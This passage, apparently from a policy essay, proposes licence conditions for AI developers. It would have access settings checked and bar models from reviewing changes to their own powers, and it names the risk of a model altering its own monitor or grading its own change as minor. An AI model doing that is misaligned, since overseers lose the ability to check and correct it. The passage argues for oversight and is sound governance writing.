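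The share of research led by AI is also a poor trigger, because it depends on how the company defines "led". An inspector can more easily check what a model may do without a person's sign-off, since the access settings show whether it can change training code, start a large experiment or alter its own monitor. The licence could require fresh approval before a developer first gives a model any of these powers.

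As models do more of the research, they will probably also do more of the safety paperwork. The same model might propose a change, write the risk analysis, classify the change as minor and draft the record that an inspector reads. To keep the procedure meaningful, a licence could bar a model from reviewing changes to its own powers or safeguards, and require a named person to decide on each one. That person would need enough time to understand the change and the authority to reject it. If a company proposed changes faster than its people could understand them, the licence would have to require it to slow down.
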